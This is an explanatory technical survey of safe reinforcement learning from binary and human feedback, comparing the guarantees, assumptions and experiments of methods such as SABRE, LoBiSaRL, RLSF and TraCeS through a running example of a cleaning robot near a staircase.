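*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) proves the strictest guarantee in the table, for an algorithm called SABRE. The paper's running example is a cleaning robot that must not roll off a staircase. The goal is for the robot to learn from a small number of safe/unsafe labels, which a person gives between runs, without ever doing anything unsafe while it learns.

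SABRE starts with a class F of candidate rules. Each rule f assigns +1 (safe) or −1 (unsafe) to every action a in every state s. The true rule is somewhere in F. Given a set D of labels, the candidates that remain are

$$\mathcal V(D) = \{f \in F : f(s,a) = \ell \ \text{ for every label } (s,a,\ell) \in D\}$$

and the region of disagreement for action a is the set of states where those candidates conflict:

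$$RD^a(D) = \{s : f(s,a) \ne f'(s,a) \ \text{ for some } f, f' \in \mathcal V(D)\}$$

In a one-dimensional example, the state is the weight of the laundry basket in kilograms, and the action is cutting the corner beside the top step. The robot can always take the longer route by the wall, which is safe. Under every candidate rule, cutting the corner is safe up to some weight θ and unsafe above it. Someone has labeled the action safe at 2 kg and unsafe at 8 kg, so any θ between 2 and 8 fits both labels. The region of disagreement therefore runs from 2 to 8 kg. At 5 kg, for example, the action is unsafe if θ = 4 and safe if θ = 6.

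The robot cuts the corner with baskets of up to 2 kg and goes round by the wall with anything heavier. After it goes round with a 5 kg basket, someone labels whether cutting the corner with that basket would have been safe. A "safe" label narrows the unknown range to 5–8 kg and an "unsafe" label narrows it to 2–5 kg, so the robot learns from either label without taking an action that might be unsafe.

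Numerical labels would locate the boundary between safe and unsafe weights faster. If the safety margin changed linearly with weight, and the labeler reported that the action was safe by 3 units at 2 kg and unsafe by 3 units at 8 kg, those two labels would be enough to place the boundary at 5 kg. Bennett and colleagues make the same comparison to show that binary feedback is harder to learn from because it doesn't allow much extrapolation beyond the labeled states.

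The class of rules F matters just as much. If F contained every possible rule, the robot could infer nothing about 1.9 kg from the "safe" label at 2 kg, and it would need a separate label for each weight.

### The two loops

In the basket example, unfamiliar states appear on their own, but a robot usually has to go somewhere to see one. Bennett and colleagues reject the obvious approach of pursuing the task reward, switching to the safe policy in any unresolved state, and collecting a label there. Their reasons are that it doesn't steer the robot toward the states that need labels, and that the number of labels is hard to bound because the mix of states changes with every trip.

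SABRE explores on purpose instead:

1. It fixes the set of policies that the labels so far prove safe. A policy belongs to the set if every remaining candidate rule approves every action it takes. The known safe policy always belongs.
2. It gives the robot a reward for each visit to a state in the region of disagreement, ignores the task, and trains a policy from the fixed set on that reward.
3. It runs this policy for a batch of trips, then sends the labeler every unresolved action in the states the robot saw.
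4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 several times, which is the inner loop. Then the outer loop returns to step 1, where the new labels admit more policies.

At the end, it trains a policy on the task reward, still using only policies that the labels prove safe.

The safety proof relies on the true rule always being among the remaining candidates, since the labels never rule it out. Any action that is safe under every remaining candidate is therefore safe under the true rule. The robot takes only these actions and those of the known safe policy, so it never takes an unsafe one. This holds with certainty rather than with high probability, even if training stops early.

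The harder part is showing that such a cautious robot also learns to do the task well. Let U be the highest probability, across all truly safe policies, of meeting an unresolved state during a trip of H steps. If each step earns a reward of at most 1, unresolved states can reduce the robot's expected reward by at most H × U. With 50 steps and U at 0.001, that is 0.05 out of a possible 50. Each pass of the inner loop makes unresolved states rarer. The outer loop runs H times because the robot can't explore beyond a doorway until the labels show that going through it is safe. After k rounds of the outer loop, the robot knows nearly all it needs to know about the first k steps of any safe policy.

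To come within ε of the best safe policy's reward, SABRE needs a number of trips that grows at least like H⁴/ε, but a number of labels that grows like H² log(1/ε). The basket example shows why the two differ so much. Suppose weights are spread evenly from 0 to 10 kg and θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 8. At first, six trips in ten produce a basket in the unknown range. Each label removes a third of the range on average, so after ten labels it is about 0.1 kg wide, and only one trip in a hundred calls for another. Tightening ε from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the 1/ε factor in the trips by 100 but only triples the logarithm that governs the labels. (The label bound also grows with the number of actions and the complexity of F. Practical methods for choosing queries rely on rougher measures of uncertainty.)

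Bennett and colleagues ran a small test with four actions and trips of five steps. Over 7,000 trips, SABRE needed labels for about 0.2% of the state–action pairs it met, took no unsafe actions, and ended with about as much reward as plain PPO, which took many. A program supplied the labels from a hidden linear rule, and F consisted of linear rules. The test therefore satisfied the proof's safety assumptions by design:

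- **A known safe policy.** The robot always has something safe to do, such as standing still.
- **A correct class.** The true rule belongs to F. Bennett and colleagues call their dependence on these first two assumptions a major limitation.
- **Labels without errors.** The labeler always reports the true rule's answer.

### When the robot may run out of safe actions

A car traveling at 100 km/h one meter from a brick wall has no safe action left, not even for a Formula One driver. With this example, Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, object to the assumption that a known safe action exists in every state. A laundry robot that is already sliding toward the stairs is in the same position. Their algorithm, LoBiSaRL, has to look ahead, and it has to do so when the same action can lead to different next states. At every step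 t of a trip that ends at step T, it must satisfy

$$P\big(\text{every action from step } t \text{ to step } T \text{ is safe}\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Without a safe policy to fall back on, it needs other assumptions. The probability that an action is safe must be a logistic function of a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights. Similar situations must have similar features. The robot must also have a conservative policy, such as moving slowly, that changes its state by no more than a fixed distance per step. Other policies may change the state faster, but only in proportion to how far their actions differ from the conservative ones.

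These assumptions let LoBiSaRL treat safety as a budget. Suppose the robot wants each action to be 99.9% safe, which takes a score of 6.9. Its current action scores at least 9. Ten steps remain, and even conservative driving could lower the score by 0.15 per step, or 1.5 in all. That leaves 0.6 to spend on faster moves, now or later. When the budget runs out, the robot must drive conservatively for the rest of the trip. If every action is 99.9% safe, the chance that all ten are safe is about 99%. (The theorem in the paper raises the chance of harm, rather than the chance of safety, to the power of the number of steps, apparently by mistake.)

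The lower limit on the current score is the higher of two estimates. One is a statistical confidence bound from the labels so far, which is loose at first. The other uses only the assumption of smooth change, so it works before there are many labels. Unlike SABRE, LoBiSaRL gets labels only for actions the robot takes. It learns about danger by extrapolating from safe experience, and it tolerates random label errors as long as they average to zero.

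Wachi and colleagues tested LoBiSaRL in 100 randomly generated grid worlds of 20 × 20 squares, where a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time. It took no unsafe actions and earned 76% of the reward of an agent that ignored safety. An agent that checked only whether its current action was safe earned 86%, but took 3.3 unsafe actions on average, because moves in unintended directions sometimes left it with no safe options. This supports the argument for looking ahead. As in the SABRE test, the experimenters defined safety with the same kind of formula that the algorithm assumes.

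Whether LoBiSaRL's assumptions are easier to meet depends on the task's length, because the allowance for conservative driving grows with the number of steps remaining. At 0.15 per step, the robot would need a reserve of 75 points to start a 500-step trip, and few starting positions would provide that.

### Proofs about average violation

SABRE and LoBiSaRL judge single actions. The remaining proofs concern the expected cost of a whole policy, which is the quantity a CMDP limits. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) adapts the Lagrangian approach to human answers without training a reward or cost model. Several evaluators answer each question, and the algorithm converts the share who gave each answer into a difference in cost by inverting the Bradley-Terry formula or another known formula of the same kind. For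 example, if 75% of evaluators call a trip safe, inverting the Bradley-Terry formula gives a cost 1.1 units below the threshold.

For the faster of their two algorithms they prove, up to a constant factor,

$$\mathbb E\Big[\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} J_c(\pi_k) - d\Big]_+ \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\sqrt K} + L\sqrt{\frac{\log M}{M}} + \frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}$$

where K is the number of policies run in training, M the number of evaluators per question, and H the length of the trips they watch. L measures how strongly a small error in the share of answers distorts the estimated cost, and [x]₊ is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. The first term shrinks with more training and the second with more evaluators. The third, for the harm that would have occurred after the recording ended, shrinks with longer trips. At the γ of 0.9 and 80 steps in their simulations it is only about 0.002.

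The positive part applies to the average rather than to each policy, so policies that stay under the limit can offset those that violate it. The algorithm also starts trips from every combination of state and action, including the dangerous ones. A simulator allows this, but on a real landing it would mean putting the robot at the edge of the stairs and driving it forward. The paper's second algorithm avoids this by comparing trips under the current policy with trips under a slightly altered one, but its guaranteed rate is slower, so halving the training term takes 16 times as many policies instead of four times as many.

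### Keeping every policy within the limit

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that trying out slightly altered versions of a policy can itself be unsafe, because a small change may push a policy that is just inside the safety limit over it. They define safe exploration to cover every policy run during training, including the altered ones run only to gather feedback.

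Their method replaces the Lagrange multiplier with a log barrier. With m constraints, it maximizes

$$J_r(\pi) + \eta \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\big(d_i - J_{c_i}(\pi)\big)$$

The quantity inside the logarithm is the margin, the amount by which the expected cost is below its limit. Chen and colleagues write the constraints in terms of harmlessness, but the algebra is the same. As the margin approaches zero, its logarithm falls toward negative infinity, so the training objective pushes the policy away from the limit before a violation occurs. A Lagrange multiplier rises only after a violation. The strength of the barrier's push is η divided by the margin, so with η at 0.05, it is 0.1 at a margin of 0.5 and 1 at a margin of 0.05.

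The algorithm sees neither rewards nor costs, so people have to supply everything it needs. It uses three channels of feedback:

| Question to the evaluators | What the algorithm estimates from the answers |
|---|---|
| Which of two trips did the task better? | The direction in which to change the policy for more reward |
| Which of two trips was safer? | How a change in the policy would affect each cost |
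| Was this trip acceptable? | The present margin for each constraint |

The first two channels compare a trip from the current policy with one from an altered copy. Both trips use the same random numbers, so they stay identical until the two policies choose different actions, which removes much of the noise from the comparison. Comparisons do not locate the threshold for any cost learned from them, so the third channel is necessary.

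An overestimated margin would make the barrier push too weakly, so the algorithm uses a lower confidence bound. If the estimate is 0.3 and the possible error is 0.1, it treats the margin as 0.2. It also limits how far the policy can move in one update, so that no margin shrinks by more than half. Repeated halving could still bring a margin close to zero, but near the boundary the barrier dominates the update and pushes the policy back. Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no policy breaks a limit at any point in training. The proof assumes that the starting policy is within every limit by a known amount and that, near a boundary, some change to the policy always improves all the tight margins at once.

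They compared the method with Liu and colleagues' second algorithm in a small simulated problem with three constraints, using ten runs of 2,000 updates. The reward gap is the shortfall in reward relative to the best policy that meets the constraints.

| Feedback | Method | Updated policies that broke a limit | Worst margin of any policy run | Final reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 evaluators per question | Log barrier | 0% | +0.052 | 0.58 |
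| 64 evaluators per question | Primal-dual | 66.6% | −0.192 | 0.08 |
| 8 evaluators per question, fewer trips | Log barrier | 0% | +0.048 | 0.93 |
| 8 evaluators per question, fewer trips | Primal-dual | 68.9% | −0.242 | 0.18 |

The primal-dual method's average margin over the second half of training was close to zero, as its theorem suggests, but about two-thirds of its policies broke a limit. The log-barrier method was safer but improved reward less. The starting policy scored 3.87 and the best permitted policy 5.31. The log-barrier method achieved about 35% of that improvement with the noisier feedback and about 60% with 64 evaluators, compared with 94% for the primal-dual method with 64 evaluators. With 64 evaluators, doubling the number of compared pairs reduced the log-barrier method's gap to the best permitted policy from 0.58 to 0.48, which suggests that uncertainty about the effect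 of each update accounts for part of the gap.

A second test adjusted eight parameters of a small language model, again with simulated evaluators. The log-barrier method raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74 without a measured violation. Its smallest estimated margin was 0.025, with a standard error of about 0.05, so a brief violation can't be ruled out. The primal-dual method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies had an estimated margin below zero.

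In both experiments, the researchers estimated confidence ranges from the data and set some constants from measurements of the problem, instead of using the proof's worst-case values. So the experiments show that the approach can work with less data than the theorem requires, but the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them.

### What the guarantee costs in human answers

To get within about ε of the best permitted reward, the log-barrier method needs a number of answers on the order of

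$$\varepsilon^{-8} + n^5\,\varepsilon^{-7}$$

where n is the number of adjustable parameters in the policy. Halving the error multiplies the leading term by 2⁸, or 256. Making it ten times smaller multiplies that term by 100 million.

The exponent of 8 comes from multiplying three factors. The number of updates grows like ε⁻². Each update needs about ε⁻⁴ trips, because the barrier divides by the margin, which magnifies small errors in the margin near the boundary. Each trip needs about ε⁻² evaluators, because a yes or no contains little information. With directly observed rewards and costs, the last factor would disappear, and halving the error would multiply the leading term by 64.

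The second term may matter more in practice, because modern policies have millions of parameters or more. Even with only eight parameters, n⁵ is 32,768, so if the constants are similar, the second term is larger unless ε is below about 0.00003.

The constants are also large, because converting answers into costs requires measuring how rarely evaluators disagree with the true order, as with the trips costing 10 and 200 in the previous section. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the constant L is about 790 at the simulated problem's γ of 0.85, and about 485 million at a γ of 0.95, where totals can be three times as large. The bound on the number of trips contains the square of L.

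Even the experiments, which used much smaller samples, would require more answers than human labelers could realistically give. The language-model test used about 524,000 simulated answers per update, or 157 million over a run of 300 updates. At five seconds per answer, one person working without a break would need 25 years.

Human labels don't guarantee that a robot never acts unsafely, because a policy can meet a limit on expected cost and still occasionally make the robot fall down the stairs. SABRE would rule out those falls if its assumptions held.

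### The assumption likeliest to fail with people

A safe starting point is often realistic, since many robots can stand still or move slowly. The chosen class of rules may well be wrong, but engineers can choose a larger one, which requires more labels. With human labelers, SABRE's assumption that labels contain no errors is the most likely to fail. If a careful person gets 2% of labels wrong, the chance of a hundred correct labels in a row is 13%.

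One labeling error can break the guarantee. Suppose cutting the corner is safe only up to 5 kg, but someone mistakenly marks it safe at 6 kg. SABRE then discards every rule with θ below 6, including the true one. Weights between 5 and 6 kg leave the region of disagreement, so the robot starts cutting the corner with them, and the algorithm requests no more labels for them. If a later label contradicts the mistake, no candidate rule fits all the labels, and the algorithm has no procedure for that case.

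Taking the majority answer from five people would help if they made mistakes independently. If each were wrong 2% of the time, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 questions. But people who watch the same video tend to miss the same things, and if a camera angle hides the edge of the step, all five may approve the trip.

The other proofs allow for noisy answers, but only under certain assumptions. LoBiSaRL's proof assumes that errors average out, and the proofs for the two policy-level methods assume independent evaluators and a known formula that links cost to their answers. Suppose a policy is over its limit by 0.5, and every evaluator underestimates the cost of its trips by 1. Their answers will then indicate a margin of 0.5 below the limit. Adding evaluators narrows the confidence range around that wrong value, which raises the lower bound on the margin and lets the algorithm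 take larger risks.

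## Experiments that give every step its segment's label

SABRE and LoBiSaRL learn from labels on single actions. Chirra and colleagues designed Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF) to use one label for a whole segment or trajectory. It treats every step of an unsafe segment as unsafe. Whether this works depends on how often the harmless steps in unsafe segments also appear in safe ones.

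### Why the exact likelihood is hard to train on

In RLSF every step has a cost of 0 or 1. Let p(s, a) be the model's probability that action a is safe in state s. Since one unsafe step makes a segment unsafe, the model multiplies the probabilities of all its steps:

$$P(\text{segment is safe}) = \prod_{t} p(s_t, a_t)$$

With y = 1 for a safe label and y = 0 for an unsafe one, the cross-entropy loss is

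$$\mathcal L_{\text{exact}} = -\mathbb E\Big[\,y \sum_t \log p(s_t,a_t) + (1-y)\log\Big(1 - \prod_t p(s_t,a_t)\Big)\Big]$$

But the product of the step probabilities shrinks very quickly. If the model gives each step of a 1,000-step run a 99% chance of being safe, it gives the whole run a chance of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If a person then labels the run unsafe because a wheel went over the top step, the model's prediction already matches that label almost perfectly, so training barely changes the probability of any step, including the bad one. The problem is worse for an untrained model that starts every step at 50%, because its product is about 10⁻³⁰¹, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero.

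Chirra and colleagues tried this loss on whole trajectories and measured its gradients, which determine how much each update changes the network. Within a few updates, the gradients either vanished or exploded.

### Copying the label to every step

RLSF changes one term. It replaces 1 − ∏p, the probability that at least one step is unsafe, with ∏(1 − p), the probability that all of them are. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the loss now splits into a separate term for each step:

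$$\mathcal L_{\text{copy}} = -\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \Big(y \log p(s_t,a_t) + (1-y)\log\big(1-p(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

This is ordinary classification of single steps, each with the label of its segment. The software splits the segments into steps, draws steps at random and trains the network on them. An unsafe step always gets the label "unsafe", and a safe step gets it too if its segment contains an unsafe step.

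Chirra and colleagues prove that this surrogate loss is never lower than the exact one, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the exact loss. However, that bound can be far above the exact loss. For example, if a 1,000-step trip has one unsafe step and a model classifies every step correctly with 99% confidence, the exact loss is practically zero, but the surrogate loss is about 4,600 because 999 safe steps are labeled unsafe. Training on this trip alone would push the model toward classifying safe steps as unsafe, and only safe trips through the same states can counteract that.

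The optimum makes this precise. Suppose a particular state and action occur g times in safe segments and b times in unsafe ones. Their part of the loss is −g log p − b log(1 − p), and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{g}{p} = \frac{b}{1-p} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{g}{g+b}$$

So p is the share of labels that are safe. RLSF gives a step a cost of 1 if p is below ½, which happens when unsafe labels outnumber safe ones.

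Suppose a robot makes 100 laundry trips, each with one label, and goes over the top step in 20 of them. Every trip uses the corridor, but most of the safe trips never cross the open landing between the corridor and the stairs.

| Place | Safe trips through it | Unsafe trips through it | p | Learned cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 80 | 20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Landing | 5 | 18 | 0.22 | 1 | 0 |
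| Stair edge | 0 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The model classifies the corridor and the edge correctly but flags the landing as unsafe, though it is harmless. A robot on the landing was usually on its way to the edge, and counting labels can't distinguish a place that causes harm from one that tends to precede it.

### When the overestimate is on the safe side

Chirra and colleagues also work out how far the learned cost ĉ exceeds the true cost c for a fixed policy:

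$$J_{\hat c}(\pi) - J_c(\pi) = \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf 1\big[(s_t,a_t) \text{ is safe but } b > g\big]\Big]$$

The right-hand side counts the policy's visits to safe steps that the model flags, with later visits discounted. It can't be negative, so a policy that keeps its learned cost within the limit must also keep its true cost within it. This is the sense in which the method is conservative. (RLSF takes the limit as given and learns only the cost.)

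Overestimating cost reduces reward. A robot that spends 30 steps crossing the landing on every trip and never touches the edge has a true cost of 0, but its learned cost is 30 if γ is 1. Under a limit of 25, the robot would have to give up this harmless route.

The result requires labels for every state and action that the policy encounters, because p is undefined where g and b are both zero. In practice, a neural network still produces an estimate where there are no labels, and that estimate may be too low. The result also treats each state separately, whereas a network gives similar states similar costs and could miss a small unsafe region surrounded by safe states.

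Labels must also be correct, although the cutoff at ½ gives some protection against errors. If labelers wrongly marked one of the 20 trips over the edge "safe", p at the edge would be 0.05 and the model would still flag the edge. The cutoff does not help when the robot has met a danger only once or when labelers consistently overlook it.

In slides about the method, Chirra and colleagues state a milder assumption, that each safe state appears in at least one safe segment. They add that only one-step segments guarantee this, though longer ones work in practice. The landing appears in five safe segments, yet the model still flags it. One appearance would be enough if the model flagged only steps that had never occurred in a safe segment, but then a single mistaken "safe" label on a segment containing the stair edge would stop the model from flagging the edge. With the cutoff at ½, the landing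 needs 13 more safe crossings to make its safe and unsafe counts equal, at 18 each.

Those crossings may never happen. Once the model assigns the landing a cost, the robot learns to avoid it, so no new labels correct the mistake. If the model instead underestimates a danger, the robot goes there, and new labels can then raise the cost. Chirra and colleagues suggest that this loop, together with forgetting, explains why policies were too cautious when they kept only the latest 100,000 labels, about two rounds' worth.

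### How long a segment can be

A harmless step can inherit an "unsafe" label only from another step in its own segment. If people labeled the laundry trips in ten-step segments, a step at the edge could affect the labels of steps at most nine away from it. Most of the landing would be labeled safe, and only harmless steps in the strip beside the stairs could still be labeled unsafe. One-step segments would remove the overestimate, but people would have to label every step.

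How far segments can safely stretch depends on how common unsafe steps are. Suppose a fraction q of all steps is unsafe and these steps are scattered at random. A safe step in a segment of k steps then gets an "unsafe" label with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^{k-1}$$

Once a safe step has more than a ½ chance of sharing its segment with an unsafe one, even safe steps mostly get unsafe labels, and the model flags every step. If unsafe steps occur independently and make up 1% of all steps, this happens at 70 steps per segment. At 4%, it happens at 18. Real violations tend to cluster, which leaves more segments clean, so longer segments may still be usable.

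The 4% figure corresponds to Point Goal, one of the tasks on which Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF. Point Goal has a limit of 40 costly steps in a run of 1,000. A policy can satisfy that limit and still hit something in most of its runs, and anyone applying RLSF's labeling rule would mark all those runs unsafe. Labels on whole runs suit tasks with a limit of zero, where an acceptable run contains no unsafe steps.

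### Results with simulated labels

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on eleven benchmark tasks and three driving scenarios, usually with six random seeds and always with scripted, error-free labels. The benchmark tasks fall into four groups:

- **Circle:** a robot circles a point while staying between two boundary lines.
- **Position and speed limits:** a swimmer and a cart balancing a pole must stay out of a forbidden region, and three running robots must keep to half the speed that an unconstrained agent reaches.
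- **Goal:** a robot heads for a target and avoids obstacles on the way.
- **Push:** the robot must also push a block to the target.

"Point" and "Car" in the task names refer to two robot bodies. The driving scenarios are a blocked road, a lane change, and overtaking on a road with oncoming traffic.

The seven tasks in the first two groups used one label per run. Goal, Push and driving used one-step segments, so their labels were really state labels. In Goal and Push the robot touches each small obstacle only briefly, which makes a collision hard to find within a long segment. In driving, the reason was the dangerous untrained policy. The average number of labels per training run shows the difference in effort:

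| Task | Steps per run | Steps per label | Runs shown | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 500 | 500 | 890 | 890 |
| HalfCheetah (running) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,113 | 4,113 |
| Driving, blocked road | 100 | 1 | 6,242 | 624,000 |
| Car Push | 1,000 | 1 | 3,368 | 3.4 million |
| Point Goal | 1,000 | 1 | 7,892 | 7.9 million |

These totals already reflect the filter for unfamiliar states. At one label per second, 7.9 million labels would take a person three months without a break. Marking the start and end of each collision would be much faster, but someone would still have to watch nearly eight thousand runs. The staircase, like the obstacle tasks, has a short dangerous moment in a long trip, so it would probably need state labels too.

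The main comparison is with PPO-Lagrangian trained on the true cost. Two baselines learn from a safe/unsafe label on each run instead of the true cost. One imitates runs that earned enough reward and stayed within the limit, while the other imitates safe runs and handles the reward separately. Each cell below gives the total reward, then the true cost or the share of steps that broke the rule.

| Task | Limit | PPO-Lagrangian with true cost | RLSF | Baseline with the higher reward |
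|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 0 | 2,947; 0.16% | 2,783; 0.05% | 2,196; 1.58% |
| Point Goal | 40 | 26.16; 34.2 | 24.65; 35.1 | 10.86; 52.8 |
| Car Goal | 40 | 27.37; 41.7 | 24.28; 41.3 | 10.88; 33.3 |
| Point Push | 35 | 6.00; 26.1 | 2.68; 30.5 | 3.63; 45.4 |
| Car Push | 35 | 3.07; 20.5 | 1.54; 27.7 | 1.56; 36.6 |

RLSF earned roughly 80% or more of the known-cost reward on seven of the eleven benchmark tasks. These seven include both Goal tasks, neither Push task, and five of the seven tasks with whole-run labels. The whole-run results are better evidence for label copying, because a one-step segment has no other steps to copy its label to. The comparison is also demanding, since it sets RLSF's average against PPO-Lagrangian's best single run. However, PPO-Lagrangian's reward isn't always an upper limit, since another method with access to the true cost earned more on Point Push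 (10.84).

RLSF's lead over the baselines is harder to interpret. The baselines received a label for every run they generated, on the order of 10,000 in all, which Chirra and colleagues describe as an advantage. But on Goal and Push, RLSF had millions of labels that identified the exact step of each collision. Its large lead on Goal may be due as much to this extra detail as to the method. On the two Push tasks, one baseline earned at least as much reward as RLSF but exceeded the limit both times.

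In the driving scenarios, RLSF committed about as few violations as PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost, and far fewer than plain PPO. As the theory predicts, the learned cost followed the true cost closely on Point Goal, which used state labels, and was slightly too high on Point Circle, which used whole-run labels.

### Loosening the limit to compensate

Engineers could cancel out the overestimate by adding it to the limit, but they don't know its size, so Chirra and colleagues suggest adding a constant δ chosen by trial. On Car Circle, where the overestimate was comparatively large, larger values of δ gave better performance. The safety result holds only if δ is no larger than the overestimate, and checking that requires knowing the true cost.

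The overestimate depends on the policy as well as on the cost model. It is 30 for the robot that spends 30 steps on the landing, so raising the limit from 25 to 55 lets the robot use its harmless route. But if the robot later finds a way to the top step that bypasses the landing, there is no overestimate, and under the new limit it could spend 55 steps over the edge.

### Why a later test found much lower rewards

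*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* reran RLSF with its published code and got far worse results on the obstacle tasks than the RLSF paper reported. The shares below are relative to each paper's PPO-Lagrangian agent trained with the true cost.

| Task and measure | Original test | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: limit | 40 | 20 |
| Goal: RLSF reward | 24.65 | 5.78 |
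| Goal: share of known-cost reward | 94% | 25% |
| Goal: true cost | 35.1 | 8.2 |
| Push: limit | 35 | 35 |
| Push: RLSF reward | 2.68 | 1.07 |
| Push: share of known-cost reward | 45% | 22% |
| Push: true cost | 30.5 | 20.1 |

The stricter limit on Goal explains little of the drop in RLSF's share. PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost still earned 23.50 under the limit of 20. RLSF's share also fell by half on Push, where the limit was the same in both tests.

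The two papers may have used different versions of the task, but this is unlikely to be the main cause. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists three levels each of Goal and Push in the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, and neither paper states which level it used. On Goal, both used the Point robot, runs of 1,000 steps and a cost of 1 per collision, and their known-cost agents earned similar rewards. The original description includes moving obstacles as well as fixed ones, while the rerun's Goal task has only fixed ones, which would make the rerun easier, if anything.

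Segment length is the most likely explanation. The rerun's paper attributes its low rewards to labels for trajectory-level segments, though it doesn't give their exact length. The rerun also limited every method to 20,000 queries. If each query yielded one label, one-step segments would have covered only 20 runs of Goal, compared with nearly 8,000 in the original test. Chirra and colleagues' own experiment with longer segments also supports this explanation, since the overestimate grew much more on Point Goal than on Point Circle, and performance dropped sharply.

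The rest of the rerun fits this account. On the three running tasks, two of which Chirra and colleagues had tested with whole-run labels, RLSF earned 79% to 82% of the known-cost reward. The large shortfalls were on Goal and Push, where the original test had switched to state labels, and on a third obstacle task that the original test had not included.

On Goal, the rerun's cost model predicted an average cost of 89.5 per run when the true average was 8.2, so at least 81 steps per run were false alarms. The model still classified 83% of trajectories correctly as safe or unsafe, so checking its accuracy on labels would not have revealed the problem. Because the learned cost stayed above the limit of 20, the Lagrange multiplier would have kept rising, steadily increasing the penalty for harmless steps relative to the reward.

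The error can also be on the unsafe side. When Low and colleagues ran RLSF with their own checkpoint labels and a cost limit of 25, the average true cost was below 6 on five of eight tasks but reached 33.8 on one version of Car Circle, with wide variation between seeds. Their labeling allows some harm, so costly steps could be labeled "safe". RLSF's safety result is based on the assumption that this never happens.

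## Experiments that spread blame over a trajectory

RLSF copies a trajectory's label to every step and ignores the order of events. A network that processes the trajectory from start to finish can revise its estimate of the danger after each step, and the steps where the estimate rises get the blame.

Suppose such a network estimates the chance of a violation during one unsafe laundry trip as 0.1 in the laundry room, 0.1 in the corridor, 0.7 on the landing and 0.9 at the stair edge. The corridor gets zero cost because the estimate didn't change there. How the landing and the edge share the rest of the cost depends on whether the method measures changes as ratios or differences. TraCeS, the method of Low and colleagues, uses ratios, while Redistribution-based Cost Inference (RCI), which appeared in August 2026, uses differences.

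### TraCeS and the chance of still being acceptable

TraCeS assumes that violations are irreversible, so once a run has become unacceptable, no later action can make it acceptable again. A crash fits this assumption, and so does a limit on total harm. The chance that a run is still acceptable can then only fall as the run goes on, and Low and colleagues write it as a product of factors between 0 and 1, one for each step:

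$$P(\text{still acceptable after step } t) = \prod_{k=0}^{t} f_k, \qquad \hat c_k = -\log f_k$$

Each factor is the chance of still being acceptable after the step divided by the chance before it. In the example, the chances after each step are 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, so the factors are 0.9, 1, ⅓ and ⅓. The costs are 0.105, 0, 1.10 and 1.10. The landing and the edge have equal costs because each reduces the remaining chance by two-thirds.

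This method treats the landing better than RLSF did. In the earlier example of 100 laundry trips, 18 of the 23 that crossed the landing went over the edge and five ended safely. If the landing's factor is 1 and the edge's is 0, the product gives the right label for all 100 trips. A lower factor for the landing would reduce the predicted probability that the five safe crossings were safe, without improving the fit to any other trip, so training pushes the landing's factor to 1. RLSF can't learn that the landing is safe, because its loss penalizes a low cost for any step of an unsafe trip.

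Checkpoint labels also help. They came every 20 steps, or every five in the shorter tasks. If a checkpoint falls between the landing and the edge, all 23 crossings produce a "still acceptable" label that covers the landing.

Early checkpoints also ease the numerical trouble Chirra and colleagues had with long products, since the product of 20 factors of 0.99 is still 0.82. As further precautions, Low and colleagues cap the cost of a step at 7 and pretrain the estimator on existing data. Neither precaution seems essential, because agents kept their average cost within the limit on four tasks with a looser cap of 10 and, in a separate test, on four tasks without pretraining.

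The estimator is a small recurrent network, which carries a summary of the run from one step to the next. An encoder updates the summary with the latest state and action, and a decoder compares the old summary with the new one to set the cost. The decoder outputs a distribution over costs, whose spread helps to choose which runs to label. The policy also receives the summary, since the cost of a step can depend on what came before it. An earlier version of the method, described in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar, 2024), did worse on three of seven simulated-robot tasks when the policy lacked the summary.

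### Turning the product into a limit on total cost

For the estimator, the requirement that a share p of runs be acceptable means that the average of the product must be at least p. PPO-Lagrangian needs a sum over steps instead. Logarithms turn a product into a sum, but here the logarithm is outside the average. Jensen's inequality, which says that the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, moves it inside:

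$$\log \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\prod_t f_t\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \log f_t\Big]$$

If the right-hand side is at least log p, so is the left. Changing the signs gives an ordinary CMDP constraint:

$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \hat c_t\Big] \le -\log p$$

For p = 0.9, the limit is 0.105. The paper writes the limit as −log d, where d is the required share. The agent does not need the true cost or the true limit.

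The new constraint is stricter than the old one. Suppose nine trips each have a 0.99 chance of being acceptable and the tenth has a 0.2 chance. The average chance is 0.911, which meets the target, but the average cost is 0.17, which exceeds the limit of 0.105. The constraint gets stricter as the estimator becomes more confident. If the estimator detects each violation in a single step and assigns it the maximum cost of 7, the limit allows violations in only 1.5% of trips, rather than 10%.

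Low and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the gap between the two sides of the inequality:

$$\log \mathbb E[P] - \mathbb E[\log P] \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}(P)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

P is the predicted chance that a whole run is acceptable, and ε is its lowest possible value. With a cap of 7 per step, ε can be as small as e⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰ for a 1,000-step run, so the bound barely limits the size of the gap. Low and colleagues describe the bound as a worst-case diagnostic.

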